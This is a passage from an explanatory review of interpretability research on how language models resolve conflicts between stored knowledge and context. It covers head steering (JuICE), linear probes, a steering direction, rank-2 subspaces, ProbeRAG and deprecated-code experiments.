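A change to one head alters the input to heads in later layers, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the experimenter tested it alone. Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to deal with this problem:

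1. Using four example facts, the experimenter scales each head's output up and down under all three kinds of prompt. Only heads that never work against the desired source, on average, under any kind of prompt remain.
2. The experimenter selects the best five or ten heads to strengthen and the same number to weaken.
3. The model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the output s of each selected head.
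4. The model reads the prompt again, and each selected head's output o becomes

o′ = o + βs

The factor β is positive for heads that the method strengthens and negative for heads that it weakens. The experimenter chooses its value using a separate validation set, so the method needs more data than the four examples.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of the second run with a simplified transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head records which token came before each position. The second head uses this record to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, but it can also recall the fact stored for the subject. The prompt's answer wins if

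exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

where C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the head attends to the prompt's answer and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it writes the copied and recalled answers. They also show that, under further simplifying assumptions, ordinary training on both tasks produces such a head.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second head normally adds 3 to the score of "London" and 0.2 to that of "Warsaw". Both heads then appear to serve the context. If an experimenter removes the first head, the second can no longer copy, and it adds 2 to "Warsaw" and nothing to "London". Removing its output as well would leave both scores at zero. JuICE with β = −1 instead subtracts what the second head produced in the first run:

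| Intervention | Score of "London" | Score of "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.2 |
| Remove the first head | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both heads in a single run | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract both saved outputs in a second run | −3 | 1.8 |

The main tests covered six models and 11 datasets. In six of the datasets, the ParaConflict relations, the model had to give the true answer despite a false context. In the other five, it had to follow the prompt, for example by ending a proverb with an unexpected word. The table gives average accuracy, and its memory columns show results after false paragraphs. PH3 chose its heads using 200 examples. The "one run" version used JuICE's heads but scaled their outputs directly.

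| Model | Memory: unmodified | Memory: PH3 | Memory: one run | Memory: JuICE | Context: unmodified | Context: PH3 | Context: JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 34.9% | 51.9% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% | 43.4% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 50.8% | 56.5% |
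| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

The second run added between 3 and 21 points on the memory tests. JuICE's advantage over PH3 was much smaller after a single false sentence, where Llama 2 scored 82.5% with JuICE and 82.0% with PH3. This fits the explanation that heads chosen for one kind of conflict can have the opposite of the intended effect in another. Simply instructing Llama 3 to ignore the context raised its accuracy to 70.1% after a false sentence but to only 3.7% after a false paragraph.

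Llama 3's 84.7% was also higher than its 78.7% accuracy with no context. JuICE therefore did more than cancel the effect of the false paragraph, perhaps by bringing out stored facts that the model usually fails to produce.

The results for following the context are less consistent. On NQ-Swap, a set of passages with substituted answers, a simpler method called CAD did better than JuICE in three of the six models. CAD favours words that become more likely when the context is present. In StableLM, CAD scored 37.0% and JuICE scored 13.0%. Much of JuICE's higher average came from the proverbs, where Llama 3's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 75.4%.

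JuICE transferred well from capitals to the other five relations, but rewording the prompts lowered Llama 3's accuracy after false paragraphs from 84.7% to 70.7%. These tests show that the selected heads can change which answer the model gives. As with the contradictory biographies, though, the experimenter has to choose beforehand which answer to favor.

### Detecting a conflict and predicting its winner

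Probes can show when information about a conflict becomes readable. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* trains two sets of linear probes on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model begins its answer.

The first set of probes was trained to detect whether a passage agreed with or contradicted the answer the model gave to a question without context. In Llama 3 8B, their accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, began to rise around layer 8 and reached about 90% around layer 14.

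The second set of probes used only passages that contradicted the model's memory, and learned to predict whether the model would follow the passage or its memory. They did best around layers 16 and 17. The researchers infer that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict.

The order of the peaks is weak evidence for that sequence. A property can become easy for a linear probe to read some time after the model first computes it, and the model may not use the conflict signal to choose an answer. The conflict probe may also have learned to recognise edited passages, because a substituted name can make a passage implausible. The researchers used different questions for training and testing, but they did not run a text-only comparison.

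That problem is smaller for the second set, because every example contains a contradiction. Still, the subject's fame may be enough to predict which answer the model gives, even if the hidden state contains no trace of a decision. The researchers also found that, from about layer 20 to layer 30, a few numbers dominated the hidden state more when the model followed the passage. This too is only a correlation, since they did not change the hidden states. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), their follow-up, treats conflict detection as a first step and then uses sparse autoencoder features to steer the model towards one source.

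### A direction that switches between sources

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers from the context or from stored knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples so that it reliably followed two instructions, one to ignore the context and one to use only the context. They then gave it the same false context and question with each instruction. Because only the instruction differed, they could compare the hidden states that led to different answers.

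The next experiment copied attention outputs at the last token from one version of a prompt into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 reliably switched whether the answer came from the context or from the model's stored knowledge. Yet the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to carry the choice of source rather than the answer itself.

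The researchers then searched for a single direction that represents this choice at layer 16. For a direction u of length 1, the part of hidden state h along u is (u · h)u. They trained u so that exchanging only this part between the two versions would exchange the answers. To control the model without any instruction, they set the state's position along u to a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

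The model should answer from the context when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6. A question counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with this method, compared with 95% when it received written instructions.

The same direction also worked in the chat model without fine-tuning. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The original pretrained model scored 0% when given only the question, but did well with ten examples in the prompt. This transfer makes it unlikely that fine-tuning created the direction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

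This is good evidence that one direction can change which answer wins, and the exchanges between natural runs suggest that models use it when they follow an instruction about sources. It is less clear whether the same direction decides conflicts without an instruction. The winner probe peaked at nearly the same layers in the closely related Llama 3 8B, which would fit a shared direction, but the two studies did not compare their directions. The method also worked better when the model could copy the answer than when it had to use the context in a calculation.

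The result is also consistent with the finding that heads change roles. A direction at layer 16 could determine which source the model uses, while the heads that supply the answer vary with the prompt.

### Why one axis cannot measure two contributions

A direction that switches between memory and context suits cases where the two support different answers. If the prompt correctly states that Warsaw is Poland's capital, memory and context support the same answer. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) argue that a single axis cannot show how much each source contributes.

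They write the hidden state as

h = c u_C + p u_P + ξ

Here u_C and u_P are perpendicular directions of length 1 for context and parametric knowledge, c and p are the two contributions, and ξ is everything else. A probe with one direction v returns a single number:

v · h = c(v · u_C) + p(v · u_P)

Many combinations of c and p give the same reading. For example, let u_C = (1, 0) and u_P = (0, 1), and let the single axis point from memory towards context, so that v = (1, −1)/√2. The reading is then (c − p)/√2.

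| Invented case | Context c | Memory p | Reading on one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources strongly support Warsaw | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both sources weakly support Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The prompt supports Warsaw more than memory does | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Only the prompt supports Warsaw | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

In the last two rows, the experimenter cannot tell from the probe whether the model has stored the fact. With two axes, they can read c and p separately.

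The objection by Islam and colleagues limits what the direction can measure, but the same geometry shows why changing the reading along that single axis can still switch which answer wins. Suppose the prompt says London and the state is (4, 2), so the context is ahead. Changing the reading from 1.41 to −1.41 moves the state to (2, 4), which puts memory ahead. The sum of the contributions remains 6, and the experimenter can make this change without knowing either contribution separately.

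The argument follows from linear algebra and would hold for any two quantities. The method assumes that a real model keeps memory and context on two perpendicular directions, and the argument does not show this. To find the directions, Islam and colleagues instructed a model to use only memory or only context and took hidden states from those runs. They copied the relevant part of these states into a run where the model could use both, and trained each direction to produce the corresponding answer.

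They then tracked the contributions of memory and context while three models wrote explanations for their answers. The models relied slightly more on memory during the explanation. Near the final answer, their states aligned more with the context direction when the two sources conflicted and more with the memory direction when they agreed. Invented statements also aligned strongly with memory. These measurements are correlational, and when the sources agree, the answer can't independently confirm which one the model used.

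The published scores also lose some of the information that the second axis provides. Islam and colleagues divide each contribution's absolute size by the total:

context share = |c| / (|c| + |p|)

The memory share is the remainder. The first two rows of the table both become 50% context and 50% memory, so strong support from both sources again looks the same as weak support from both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the original values of c and p.

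### Acting on a conflict probe

A conflict probe can be useful in practice without revealing how a model resolves conflicts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), in a version revised in 2026, presents ProbeRAG, a system that makes models follow retrieved documents more closely. It has three stages:

1. GPT-4o splits the documents into single statements, and a program keeps those most similar to the question.
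2. The model reads each statement, and a small nonlinear probe uses its hidden state to judge whether the statement contradicts the model's memory. Special tokens mark the statements that do.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to pay more attention to the marked statements.

The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ × average of (1 − attention to marked tokens)

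Values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 worked best. Larger values increased attention to the marked conflicting statements but made the answers worse.

The probes were trained on pairs of original and altered facts. They scored 97% to 98% on new pairs from the same source and 80% to 89% on three sets of questions with documents. On one of these sets, FaithEval, ProbeRAG raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.9% to 74.4%, and on single-step questions from another set, it raised the score from 58.5% to 93.1%.

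The researchers replaced the probe with better and worse ones to test how much it mattered. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's F1 scores on FaithEval.

| Probe | Accuracy of probe | F1 score of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.7% |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3% |
| Weak | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Standard | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Strong | 87.4% | 76.3% |

This is good evidence that detecting conflicts helps the system, although removing either of the other stages lowered the score by a similar amount. It does not show that the original model uses the signal the probe detects, because ProbeRAG adds marks to the prompt and the model that responds to them has been fine-tuned. ProbeRAG also always favours the document, so a false statement planted there would get extra attention because it contradicts what the model has stored.

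### Outdated code libraries

Stored and stated answers can conflict in practical tasks such as programming, where a model may have learned functions that no longer exist. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was no longer available, sometimes offering a replacement. The models still used the old function or operator most of the time.

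The researchers also trained linear probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on the programming problems. Accuracy was mostly near chance (50%), but it reached 80.65% at the best layer of the 8B model. That peak suggests the larger model represents the two kinds of conflict in partly similar ways, but it is poor evidence for a general conflict signal because the other results were near chance.

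They then tried to change which source the models used. They subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary prompts from the average for conflicting ones, and kept only the part along the probe's direction. Adding or subtracting this vector steered the model. Their abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline. But in the detailed results, 12.6% is the overall success rate when the 8B model's question-based probe was used to steer its code, and the random baseline's rates do not appear beside it. The 3B model had a higher overall success rate, 23.1%, on capitals.

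The steering vector may contribute to the low success rates. It comes from the difference between conflicting and ordinary prompts, so it may represent the presence of a conflict more than the choice between sources. Minder and colleagues instead trained their direction to swap the two answers, with the conflict present in both prompts.

A similar gap between detection and behaviour appears when questions have no answer. In *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a linear probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.
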